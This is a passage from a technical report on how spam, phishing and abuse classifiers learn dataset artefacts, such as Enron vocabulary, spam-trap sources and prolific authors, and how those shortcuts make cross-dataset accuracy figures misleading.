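Published studies often use pairings like this. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) describes two studies that combined Nazario with SpamAssassin. Atawneh and Aljehani reached an F1 of 99.55%, and Altwaijry and colleagues reached 99.66%. All the harmless emails in these two studies must have come from SpamAssassin, since Nazario has none. Zhang and colleagues reported 99.97% accuracy on 660,985 emails, of which 517,401 were harmless Enron messages. These made up 94% of the harmless class, so a model could get most of its score by recognising Enron messages. Mendes and colleagues say this reliance on Enron might introduce bias.

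### How the TREC organisers disguised merged mail

The people who built the TREC collections understood the problem early. TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, is a series of evaluations in which research groups test their systems on the same data. For its 2005 spam track, Cormack and Lynam took about 43,000 Enron emails with complete headers and added about 50,000 spam messages from 2005. They rewrote the spam's headers so that it seemed to have reached Enron's mail server between summer 2001 and summer 2002, and replaced the original recipients' names and addresses with those of Enron employees in both the headers and the text.

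They then ran two spam filters on the result and searched the filters' dictionaries for words that might reveal which messages had been added. They found and removed a handful, including incorrect uses of daylight saving time and versions of server software that did not fit. Cormack later wrote that the organisers had feared some filter would detect the forgery, but that the results indicated none had. Filters gave broadly similar results on private mailboxes, where nobody had forged anything, which supports this conclusion.

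Some traces nevertheless survived. The word "enron" occurs in practically every header of the finished corpus, so its presence does not indicate the label, but the number of occurrences does. Spam makes up 75% of messages with 10 to 19 occurrences, compared with 5% of those with fewer than 10. A search through a dictionary of suspicious words could easily miss this difference in counts. The spam's text could also contradict its new headers. Champa and colleagues quote a TREC 2005 message advertising a training course in February and March 2005, about three years after the period the headers were meant to suggest. Their classifier labelled the message legitimate despite the date, but a model could have used the date to identify it as spam.

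For the 2006 English collection, the organisers crawled ham from the web and matched each added spam message with a ham message, copying its recipient, server and time frame. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* puts the added spam at about 38,000 messages, but its table lists only 24,912 spam messages in total. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) gives about 22,000, which fits the table.

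The Chinese collection of the same year took its ham from a mailing list and its spam from a spam trap in the same internet domain. The organisers altered the spam to match the servers and dates of the ham, and removed signature files and kinds of HTML that occurred in only one class. In a trial run, the corpus was still "quite easy to classify". People on one mailing list write about a limited range of things, so the remaining difference may simply have been the topic, which changing the headers would not remove.

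*TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam) avoided the merger by releasing all 75,419 messages that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007, so its spam and ham come from the same server and period. This is the soundest design of the collections in the table, but it does not ensure that every cue generalises. One recipient accounts for 30,388 of the messages, so that person's name and interests could still indicate whether a message is spam if their mix of spam and ham differs from everyone else's.

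Even a real mailbox has such markers. In one private mailbox that the TREC organisers used in 2005, four mailing lists supplied 48% of the ham and three correspondents another 12%. For that person's filter, the list names are good evidence of ham. They become artefacts when a developer trains a filter on that mailbox and sells the filter to someone else.

### Text messages from two countries

The SMS Spam Collection is the standard dataset for text messages. Reportedly, most of its legitimate messages came from students in Singapore, and much of its spam came from a British website where people complained about unwanted texts. If so, the classes differ by country as well as by intent. "Lah" and "lor", particles common in Singaporean English, would indicate a harmless text, while a pound sign or a British premium-rate number would indicate spam.

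The pound sign can be hard to classify as a real or spurious cue. Prize scams mention money more often than messages between friends do, so a currency sign is some evidence of a scam anywhere. But if nearly all the harmless texts in the training data come from a country that uses dollars, the trained classifier will give the pound sign far too much weight. It could then give a high scam score to a British user's text saying "you owe me £5" and a low score to a scam that offers a prize in Singapore dollars.

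### Merged sets and renamed copies

Many developers download a ready-made file from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and never see the original collections. Kaggle's *Phishing Email Dataset* combines Enron-Spam, Ling-Spam, CEAS 2008, Nazario, Nigerian Fraud and SpamAssassin, and has 42,891 malicious and 39,595 legitimate emails. It is almost certainly a pool of the versions that Champa and colleagues cleaned, because the number of legitimate emails matches their total for these six collections and the number of malicious emails differs by one.

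Its description equates spam with phishing. Champa and colleagues count only 4,896 malicious emails, or 11% of the total malicious emails, from the two collections of phishing and fraud. The other 89% come from spam collections, where much of the mail only advertises something. In the corpus that Mendes and colleagues built, about 89% of the malicious emails before cleaning also came from spam collections, in this case TREC's. They justify merging spam and phishing by arguing that phishing is a kind of spam and that both are unsolicited and deceptive. This is reasonable for a filter that should block both, but a high score from a model trained on the merged data does not mean that an email is meant to steal a password.

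In the classifier of Chakravorty and colleagues, "med" and "medication" are among the strongest signs of phishing, presumably because of old advertisements for pills. When the developers wrote a harmless marketing email offering 50% off all products for a weekend, the model gave it a phishing score of 90%. They attribute this to urgent language that marketing shares with phishing, but a model that learned "phishing" largely from advertisements would very likely give a marketing email a high score.

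Dataset names on sharing sites can also be misleading. One of the three "email" datasets in that study, titled *Spam email dataset*, has classes of 747 and 4,825 messages. The common Kaggle version of the SMS Spam Collection has the same class sizes, so part of this email detector's training data probably consists of text messages. The paper also lists the 747 as legitimate and the 4,825 as phishing, the reverse of what one would expect, and it swaps the two class sizes that Champa and colleagues give for Enron-Spam. The mistake seems limited to the description, because the paper's table of test results labels the classes correctly and "enron" counts as evidence of legitimate mail.

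The TREC 2007 mail is available under several names, including two on Kaggle: *Spam-Ham Text Dataset(TREC 2007)*, a subset of 16,869 messages, and *Emails For Spam Or Ham Classification (Trec 2007)*. These two titles at least name the source. A developer who trains on one copy and tests on another believes the model has passed a cross-dataset test, but many of the test messages may have been in the training data. Datasets that share only a source have a milder version of this problem. Enron-Spam and TREC 2005 both take their ham from Enron, so a model that has learned from one to treat the word "Houston" as a sign of ham will keep that advantage on the other.

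Collections also contain duplicates. Champa and colleagues found 70,100 among the 137,701 messages they decoded from CEAS 2008, and 20,079 among 37,786 from TREC 2006. In TREC 2006, the duplicates were mostly spam. Cleaning reduced the ham by 4%, from 12,910 messages to 12,411, and the spam by 84%, from 24,912 to 4,005. Training on the raw collection therefore gives a great deal of weight to the wording of a few spam campaigns, as in the example of the email that mentioned Rotterdam. The cleaned version is better but probably still has near-duplicates, such as copies of a template with a different name in each, because the procedure removed an email only if its body was identical to another's.

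Merging collections that overlap can produce contradictory labels. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) uses a Kaggle corpus of 365,448 messages labelled as spam, ham or phishing, and reports 12,477 label conflicts. The developers resolved these by majority vote, which makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct. They also limited how much each source could contribute, so that no single corpus's vocabulary would dominate training. Such a limit reduces the influence of a large source such as Enron, but the artefacts of a small single-class source still predict the label perfectly.

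### A test on six collections

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, measured several of these effects on the same six collections that the popular Kaggle file combines. They used TF-IDF features with two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier. The latter also adds up weighted features but chooses the weights to leave a wide margin between the classes.

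The first experiment tested how easily a model can tell which collection an email came from. Logistic regression identified the source of 97.2% of emails, and the support vector classifier 98.1%. Always answering "CEAS 2008", the largest of the six collections, would be right about 47% of the time on their cleaned versions. The collections therefore differ in ways that simple word counts can detect.

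In the cleaned versions, a model that knew only an email's collection and answered with that collection's more common class would be right about 59% of the time, not 97%. A model that called every email malicious would be right 52% of the time. The collection completely determines the label for Nazario and Nigerian Fraud, but those two make up only 6% of the emails. For the rest, the greater danger is differences in source within each collection. Enron-Spam, for example, combines email from employees' mailboxes with spam from elsewhere, and a test that treats it as one source cannot detect that division.

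Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan therefore also examined which features the phishing detectors used. They inspected the features with the largest weights, removed suspected artefacts from the data, and masked chosen groups of features to see how the models responded. They conclude that the models rely partly on corpus markers, date tokens, header terms, and words from web addresses and domains. A corpus name or a year is an artefact, but a suspicious domain can be a real sign of phishing, so a drop in performance after masking domain terms would not prove that the model had used a shortcut.

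Models trained on a single collection were unstable on the others, with F1 varying a good deal between pairs. Training on five collections and testing on the sixth gave steadier results:

| Model | Lowest F1 on an unseen collection | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.820 | 0.899 |
| Linear support vector classifier | 0.761 | 0.891 |

Pooling probably helps because a mark of one collection can no longer explain most of the labels, so training gains more from features that work in several places. But these F1 figures are hard to compare with each other, because the collections contain such different shares of malicious mail. If a held-out collection is all phishing, there are no false positives, and precision is 1 as soon as the model flags anything. F1 then depends only on recall R:

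F1 = 2R/(1 + R)

Nazario contains only phishing, so an F1 of 0.82 on it would mean that the model caught about 70% of the emails, and an F1 of 0.76 would mean 61%. A useless detector that flags every email would get an F1 of 1 on Nazario. At the class sizes in the first table, it would get 0.72 on CEAS 2008, 0.64 on Enron-Spam, 0.46 on SpamAssassin and 0.28 on Ling-Spam. An F1 of 0.82 is therefore respectable on Ling-Spam but poor on Nazario. A test on phishing alone also cannot measure false alarms such as Tom's invoice, so Nazario and Nigerian Fraud need ham from the same period and kind of mailbox before they can serve as a full test.

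The study also varied the share of phishing in training and in use. Models trained with a high share kept high recall at a fixed threshold, but recall fell sharply once the researchers limited the number of alerts. Security teams work under such limits because someone has to read each alert. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, the classifier flagged 90 of the 100 malicious emails and 330 harmless ones. If a team can check only 100 of those 420 alerts and picks them at random, it will find about 21 malicious emails, so recall drops from 90% to about 21%. Checking the highest-scoring alerts first should find more, unless artefacts have given harmless emails the highest scores.

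Models trained with a low share of phishing had the opposite problem. When phishing became common, the messages they flagged were usually phishing, but they missed much more of it and their scores were less well calibrated. This part of the failure can occur without any artefact, because the starting logit still reflects the low share of phishing in the training data. If recall falls on a new collection, developers should therefore compare its share of phishing with that of the training data before blaming a shortcut.

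A neural classifier could use the same cues, although both models in the study are linear, so the results do not show how strongly it would rely on them. If word counts alone identify the source of 97% of emails, a neural network that reads the same text has at least that information. It may also be able to use word order, capital letters and the odd spacing of Enron-Spam, which a typical TF-IDF pipeline throws away. Pretraining may still reduce the network's reliance on the source. Deleting "enron" and "houston" from the vocabulary, a remedy similar to one Chakravorty and colleagues propose, would probably help a neural model less than a linear one, because the network could still recognise Enron's mail from the way its employees wrote about gas contracts and meetings.

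## How far does accuracy fall on mail from another source?

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan tested only linear models, so their results don't show whether a neural classifier loses less accuracy on mail from a new source. In *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with six trained detectors. Five use TF-IDF features: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest, a support vector machine, and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network). The sixth is DistilBERT, fine-tuned on the text itself.

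The study used eight datasets: CEAS 2008, SpamAssassin, TREC, two versions each of Enron and Ling-Spam, and a 2024 collection called Chataut after its first author. Each model was trained on 70% of one dataset, then tested on the remaining 30% and on test portions of the other seven. The F1 scores were averaged over five different random splits. These repeats show how much a score depends on the split, but not how much it would vary across new sources.

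The table gives DistilBERT's scores and omits the second versions of Enron and Ling. The last row gives the F1 of a detector that flags every email, a figure that is not from the paper.

| Trained on | CEAS | Enron | Ling | SpamAssassin | TREC | Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | **1.00** | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Enron | 0.80 | **0.99** | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Ling | 0.81 | 0.71 | **1.00** | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
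| SpamAssassin | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.74 | **0.98** | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| TREC | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 | **0.99** | 0.56 |
| Chataut | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | **1.00** |
| Flag everything | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

DistilBERT had an F1 of at least 0.98 on every dataset it had trained on. The version trained on CEAS scored 1.00 on CEAS but 0.67 on SpamAssassin. At SpamAssassin's class sizes, a detector with an F1 of 0.67 could be catching all the malicious mail while flagging 41% of the harmless mail, missing half the malicious mail while flagging no harmless mail, or doing something in between.

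Averaged over all eight training sets, F1 on other datasets fell by 0.27 for DistilBERT and by 0.31 to 0.36 for the five word-count models. These averages understate the problem, because they include tests in which a model trained on one version of Enron or Ling was tested on the other version, and its F1 barely fell. Pajola and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may generalise better because it doesn't depend on a fixed vocabulary. That fits the earlier point that pretraining can make the real signs of a threat easier to use, though clearly not enough to prevent a large drop.

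### A detector that flags everything

As the earlier figures for CEAS 2008 and Enron-Spam showed, a detector that flags every email can still get a respectable F1. Its recall is 1 and its precision is simply p, the share of malicious emails in the test set, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

CEAS has 21,829 malicious emails out of 39,126, so p is 0.558 and F1 is 0.72.

In the table, the Chataut row is almost identical to the flag-everything row, and the same is true for the other five models. All six score between 0.98 and 1.00 on Chataut itself, and all 42 of their scores on the other seven datasets are within 0.03 of the flag-everything value. Those values range from 0.27 to 0.72, so the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and F1 scores alone can't prove how a model labelled each email, but it seems very likely that every model trained on Chataut labelled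 almost all mail from the other datasets as phishing. If so, the average drop of 0.48 or 0.49 that the paper reports for these models mostly reflects how much phishing the other datasets contain.

Chataut is 80% phishing, so a model trained on it starts with a logit of about +1.4 towards phishing before it processes any text. The models may have learned to recognise something particular to Chataut's harmless emails and to classify everything else as phishing. Pajola and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong, partly because two language models with no training on any of these datasets also did badly on Chataut. But random labelling errors would also have lowered the scores of models trained and tested on Chataut. If the labels are wrong, the errors must follow a pattern that a word-count model can learn, and that pattern would also be an artefact.

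Results are no better in the other direction. No model trained on a single other dataset scored above 0.87 on Chataut, while flagging everything scores 0.89. This is weaker evidence, since a detector that caught 77% of Chataut's phishing without a false alarm would also score 0.87, and most people would much prefer it to one that flags everything. A score below the baseline therefore doesn't mean that a model is useless, but a score that follows the baseline from dataset to dataset is a much worse sign.

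DistilBERT's results are much better without Chataut. The full grid has 38 combinations of training and test set that don't involve Chataut, not counting pairs of versions of the same dataset. DistilBERT beat the baseline in all of them, while logistic regression clearly beat the baseline in only about half. So DistilBERT had learned something that applied to other datasets, even where its score fell a long way.

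### Training on seven datasets and testing on the eighth

Pajola and colleagues also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, and the results look much better at first. The five word-count models scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on the dataset left out, while DistilBERT ranged from 0.46 to 1.00. There are two reasons to doubt the researchers' conclusion that developers with plenty of data from different sources may do better with TF-IDF models than with DistilBERT.

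One is that most of the datasets left out had a close relative among the seven in training. Leaving out one version of Enron still leaves the other. TREC is related to Enron too. The researchers took their TREC data from Champa and colleagues, whose cleaned versions of the three TREC collections hold 125,587 emails in total. The dataset has 123,232 emails, more than any two of those versions together, so it presumably includes TREC 2005, whose ham comes from Enron. The table sorts the results by whether the training data contained a relative:

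| Dataset left out | Relative still in training | DistilBERT | Multilayer perceptron | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, version 1 | Enron version 2, TREC | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Enron, version 2 | Enron version 1, TREC | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Ling, version 1 | Ling version 2 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Ling, version 2 | Ling version 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| TREC | Both versions of Enron | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
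| CEAS | None obvious | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Chataut | None obvious | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| SpamAssassin | None obvious | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.45 |

DistilBERT scored at least 0.95 on the five datasets that had a related dataset in training and at most 0.72 on the three that didn't. On CEAS and SpamAssassin, it matched a baseline that flags every message. It had scored 0.86 and 0.84 on these two when trained on TREC alone, so adding six more datasets made it worse. Chataut was one of the six each time and may have taught the model to flag anything unfamiliar, but nobody has tested this by also leaving out Chataut.

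*CyberCane* (2026) also documents leakage in a current phishing benchmark, meaning that information about the test data reaches the model during training.

The other reason for doubt is that the word-count scores look too high. The multilayer perceptron never scored above 0.75 on Chataut or 0.79 on SpamAssassin when trained on any one other dataset, but it supposedly scored 0.98 and 0.94 when trained on seven. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan found that pooling datasets helps, but so large a gain would be remarkable on test datasets unrelated to any of the training datasets.

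The paper also tests the models trained on seven datasets on held-out mail from those same seven. Logistic regression averaged 0.90 on this mail and 0.91 on the datasets left out of training. The random forest averaged 0.91 on both, and the multilayer perceptron averaged 0.92 and 0.93. But DistilBERT averaged 0.95 on mail from its training sources and 0.84 on the datasets left out. One explanation is that the chart mistakenly shows same-source scores for the five word-count models. This is only a suspicion, but the code and complete results are public, and anyone relying on the advice to prefer TF-IDF should check them first.

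### New mail written by a language model

The third test avoids the problem of related datasets, because the researchers created the test mail themselves. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, invent companies and employees, then write harmless and phishing emails to each employee. The dataset, E-PhishLLM, has 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German. The detectors were trained on English, so the researchers tested them only on the English part, which has 5,996 phishing emails and 5,506 harmless ones.

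Models trained on a single dataset had F1 scores from 0 to 0.73, and no model trained on all eight scored above 0.75. Flagging every message would score 0.69, so even the best models did only slightly better than that. The models trained on Chataut scored between 0.69 and 0.71, so they appear to have flagged everything.

Other models failed in the opposite way. The random forest trained on CEAS scored 0.071, which at these class sizes means it caught between 4% and 7% of the phishing. Naive Bayes trained on CEAS scored 0, so it caught essentially none. On CEAS itself, these two models had scored 0.99 and 0.83.

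Even the top F1 scores also don't show whether a detector would be usable in practice. A detector with an F1 of 0.75 on this set could be catching 60% of the phishing with no false alarms, which would be quite useful, or catching all of it while flagging 73% of the harmless mail, which is too much for practical use.

It is hard to say how much of this failure is due to shortcuts, because the emails are also harder to classify. Thirty people rated how convincing phishing emails from four datasets were, on a scale from 1 to 5. E-PhishLLM averaged 3.41, compared with 2.65 for Nazario, 1.57 for SpamAssassin and 1.45 for Enron. A detector could have learned real signs of a threat from the clumsy spam of 2005 and still miss a polite, well-written request to verify an account. The phishing example printed in the paper also has a placeholder where its link should be. If the English emails have the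 same placeholder, a detector that had learned to recognise suspicious web addresses would have no address to check.

The emails can't be too difficult to classify, though, since most of the language models prompted without any training scored at least 0.80 on them.

The phishing in E-PhishLLM also comes from a single language model, GPT-4o-mini. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) found that changing only the language model that wrote the phishing significantly changed the detection rate of every detector tested. The direction of the change differed between detectors, so a detector that does badly on GPT-4o-mini's phishing might do better or worse on another model's. Developers who train on E-PhishLLM to fix the problem could also produce a detector that relies on GPT-4o-mini's writing habits.

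### When only the threshold fails

F1 can fall on mail from a new source even if the model still ranks phishing above harmless email, because F1 depends on the threshold. Suppose that on familiar mail, harmless emails have logits around −2 and phishing emails have logits around +2. On mail from a new source, every logit is 4 lower, so the two groups are around −6 and −2. At a score threshold of 0.5, which is a logit of 0, the detector flags nothing and its F1 is 0. Moving the threshold to a logit of −4, or a score of about 0.02, would make the detector work as well as before.

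*Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) looked for this by measuring ROC-AUC as well as accuracy. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious email gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and chance is 0.5. The detectors use a lexicon, which is a set of word categories. One model leaves out three of these categories because the researchers suspected that the words in them revealed an email's source.

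That model had a ROC-AUC of 0.73 on a random split. When each source was left out in turn, its ROC-AUC averaged 0.71 over the four sources that contain both classes, ranging from 0.62 on CEAS to 0.84 on Ling. On average, then, the model ranked emails from an unseen source nearly as well as those in the random split, though it ranked neither very well. At the default threshold, however, it missed 71% of Nazario's emails, all of which are malicious. The researchers conclude that the features transfer as a ranking but the threshold does not. Nazario can't be used to check the ranking, because ROC-AUC is undefined when there is only one class.

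The model that kept all three suspect categories also averaged 0.71 and did much better on CEAS, at 0.80, so removing the suspected artefacts did not improve transfer on average. Either the categories were not the main source of leakage, or they contained enough real evidence to offset it.

A good ranking on new mail doesn't rule out a shortcut, because an artefact can shift all the scores together. In the earlier example with a stamp, a footer and fixed line breaks, each mark adds 4.500 to the logit if present and subtracts 2.293 if absent. If no email in an inbox has any of these marks, every logit falls by 6.88. An email that asks for login details then has a logit of 2.485 − 6.88, or about −4.4, and a score of 0.01. The detector misses all the phishing but still ranks emails with the request above those without it. If every email has all three marks, every logit rises by 13.5 and the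 detector flags everything, much as the models trained on Chataut seem to do. Those models may still rank other datasets' emails better than chance, but F1 doesn't measure this. The ranking gets worse when only some of the new emails have the marks, as in Ana's inbox, where suppliers' emails have the stamp and colleagues' emails don't.

One recent detector's ranking and threshold both appear to work on mail from new sources. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) describe a system that first scores the web addresses in an email with a random forest. If that score is uncertain, or the email has no web address, the text goes to a fine-tuned DistilBERT. They trained the system on eight collections, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.986 on held-out mail from them. On two collections not used in training, which came from spam traps and together span a decade, it reached 0.950 and 0.944.

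Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for malicious mail and the F1 for harmless mail. A detector that flags everything gets 0 for harmless mail, so its macro F1 cannot exceed 0.5. Flagging everything therefore can't explain AURA's results, which are the best evidence here that a large fall is avoidable, although the shortfall from a perfect score still grew about fourfold. Spam traps supply no harmless mail, so the harmless test emails must have come from somewhere else. If that source resembled the training data, only the malicious part of the test was new.

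The design may also have helped, since a suspicious web address is a real sign of phishing and depends less on one company's vocabulary than the text does. But the system differs from the detectors in *E-PhishGen* in its training data, its test data and its use of links, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the different results. In another case that Berjawi and colleagues cite, a combination of ten models was 99.1% accurate on familiar mail and caught 89.7% of the spam in an unseen collection.

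### Telling a shortcut from drift

A detector may also do badly on another dataset because the threat has changed. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) recommends that defences examine PDFs, images and calendar files as well as message text and links. An unwanted invitation can use calendar alarms to show the reader its link repeatedly. A detector that reads only the message text will miss an attack inside a PDF, even if it has learned the real signs of phishing well and its training data contained no artefacts.

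Differences in date alone don't explain the results above well. Chataut is from 2024 and E-PhishLLM from 2025, but the models trained on Chataut did no better than flagging everything on E-PhishLLM, as was also the case on mail from before 2010. If drift were the main cause, a one-year gap should have hurt performance much less than a gap of 15 or 20 years. This evidence is not conclusive, because E-PhishLLM is synthetic, but it is consistent with Fernando and Komninos's results on phishing addresses, where detection held up over time within a dataset but fell sharply between repositories.

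Pajola and colleagues point out that mixing datasets can also put newer mail in the training set and older mail in the test set, although a real detector can't train on future mail. Following Arp and colleagues, they recommend test data that is newer than the training data. The E-PhishLLM test meets this condition, but their grid often does not.

Automatic drift monitors don't separate the effect of a new source from the effect of time either. Fernando and Komninos propose one that compares a new sample's average distance from known phishing with its average distance from known harmless samples, and weights the result by the classifier's probability. The monitor marks a sample as abnormal if it is further than expected from what is normal for its predicted class, and many abnormal samples suggest that the model needs retraining. Such a monitor could be useful in operation, but mail from a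 new company would register as unusual in the same way as mail from a later year.

To separate the two causes, developers need mail from at least two sources and two periods, with the same share of phishing in each test. With invented F1 scores for a model trained on older mail from source A, the result might look like this:

| Test mail | Same period as training | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
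| Source A | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Source B | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Here a two-year gap lowers accuracy by 0.03, and a change of source lowers it by 0.24. Few public collections allow this comparison, because most cover one source over a single period. A company with several years of mail from two subsidiaries could make it more easily if the same people labeled all of it.

Sometimes drift and a shortcut together cause the drop in accuracy. Suppose a detector has learned that messages about parcels are scams, because most of the scams in its training data were about parcels. When criminals switch to fake tax refunds, the threat has drifted, but the detector fails only because it relied on the story and not on the demand for money or a password. Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack* that standard supervised detectors of scam phone calls tend to overfit to background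 stories, which keep changing, instead of learning the intent to deceive. In a test split by date, the resulting failure would count as drift, and retraining on tax scams would fix it until the story changed again.

There is less evidence of this kind for text messages. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that published classifiers often catch more than 99% of spam with false-positive rates below 1%. The researchers tested messaging apps, online filtering services and publicly available models. For the apps, they sent messages from a newly registered SIM card so that the filters could judge only the text, not the sender's history. Miss rates exceeded 5% even when the spam was not disguised. That is at least five times the published miss rate, but the systems tested were not the published classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how far any one model's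 accuracy fell or why.

Even in a clean comparison like the one in the invented table, the 0.24 could have causes other than a shortcut, such as harder messages, different labelling standards or a shifted threshold. Comparing ROC-AUC with F1 would reveal a shifted threshold, and relabelling a sample from both sources by the same rules would reveal different standards. To show that the classifier relies on a shortcut, developers have to change only the suspected artefact in individual emails and check whether the score changes.

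## Have detectors of abuse and prompt injection shown the same fault?

Detectors of abusive posts and of prompt injection have both learned to flag harmless text because it shares incidental features with the abuse or attacks in their training data. The abuse cases are older, and two of the clearest come from one dataset of tweets.

### Football as a sign of abuse

Abuse makes up a small share of what people post. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate of 0.1% to 3% for Twitter, so a random sample of 16,000 tweets would contain between 16 and 480 abusive ones. That is very little to train on, so people who compile datasets usually search for abusive posts.

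In 2016, Waseem and Hovy collected tweets using 17 search terms likely to occur near abuse. Their dataset of 16,165 tweets, 35% of them abusive, became by far the most used in the field. Many of the tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" occur almost only in the abusive class. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked the dataset's words by how strongly they predict abuse, all three were in the top four. In a Twitter dataset much closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults and swear words.

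They then trained a simple text classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, but a manual check found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of the 350 flagged tweets were harmless.

Deleting 25 topic words from the dataset, about 0.2% of its vocabulary, lowered the classifier's same-source F1 from 0.80 to 0.75. This drop probably understates the effect of topic words, because the researchers looked for them only among the 100 strongest predictors.

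They also trained the same kind of classifier on each of five other datasets and tested each classifier on all the other datasets. In the table, "explicit" abuse means abusive posts that contain at least one word from a list of abusive words. F1 is the average over the two classes.

| Training data | How the compilers found posts | Explicit share of abuse | F1, same source | F1, other five datasets |
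|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | Near random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.60–0.86 |
| Founta (Twitter) | Near random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Razavi (mixed) | Near random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Warner (mixed) | By topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | By topic | 44% | 0.80 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | By topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.56–0.69 |

Abuse without abusive words should be harder to detect, and classifiers trained and tested on data from the same source do score lower as such abuse becomes more common, except on the Waseem data. Topic words explain the 0.80 scored there better than success at a hard problem does, since no classifier trained on this data scored above 0.62 on any other dataset. The classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, however, scored 0.86 on Founta's tweets, almost as well as the one trained on those tweets. Moving to another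 website lowered the score very little when the compilers of both datasets had sampled close to randomly.

The six datasets also contain different kinds of text, so *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) compared random and topic-based samples from the same dataset. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 0.66 with random samples and 0.52 with topic-based ones. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was 0.34 and 0.29. Scores differed more between platforms than between sampling methods, which makes the same-source scores in the table harder to interpret. But Razo and Kübler only ran same-source tests, so their findings don't weaken the football result.

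### Two authors wrote most of the hate

The Waseem data had another artefact. In 2019, Arango, Pérez and Poblete reported in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the dataset. One wrote 44% of the tweets labelled sexist, and the other wrote 96% of those labelled racist. A classifier that only recognised these two users would have an F1 of 0.87.

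Arango and colleagues reran two published neural classifiers, by Badjatiya and colleagues and by Agrawal and Awekar, that had reported an F1 of 0.93 and 0.94 on this data:

| Test | Badjatiya | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Same data, leaks fixed | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| Same data, no author in both parts | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Another dataset (SemEval 2019) | 0.475 | 0.472 |

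The first drop is due to test data leaking into training, not to authors. Badjatiya and colleagues had extracted their features from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. Agrawal and Awekar had made three copies of every hateful tweet before splitting the data. If 85% of the data goes to training, the chance that both other copies of a test tweet also land in the test set is 0.15², or about 2%, so nearly every hateful test tweet had an identical copy in training.

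Performance dropped again when the training and test sets had no authors in common. The classifiers detected only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets, even though this test, unlike the first two, did not require them to tell sexism from racism.

The networks may have learned the most prolific authors' favourite subjects rather than their writing style. Those authors kept to the same subjects, so a split by author is partly a split by topic. The split also required at least 85% of each class in training, so the main racist author was always in the training set and only a handful of racist tweets by other people were left for the test. Either way, the networks had not learned to recognise hate from anyone else.

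Arango and colleagues tried to repair the data by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from another collection. On SemEval, F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for one classifier and from 0.22 to 0.62 for the other. Both new scores are close to the 0.59 that flagging every SemEval tweet would achieve, and the retrained classifiers flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless tweets.

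Later work still treats the problem as unsolved. A review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, cites Arango and colleagues' view that researchers had severely overestimated how well models generalise. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) trained language models on a combination of many Twitter datasets and still reported weaknesses across datasets.

### Identity terms and dialect

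A classifier can also learn to treat a word as a sign of abuse because abusers use it as an insult and the training data has too few ordinary uses of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

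About a tenth of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same share of the training comments was toxic, well over half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the word alone would add roughly 2.5 to the logit, as much as a request for login details added in the earlier invented example.

To test whether the lack of harmless uses was the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly to the training data. They measured ROC-AUC on 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, which combined fixed phrases with different identity terms. Adding the passages raised ROC-AUC from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. The improvement is small, but the comparison shows that it came from the harmless uses and not just from having more data.

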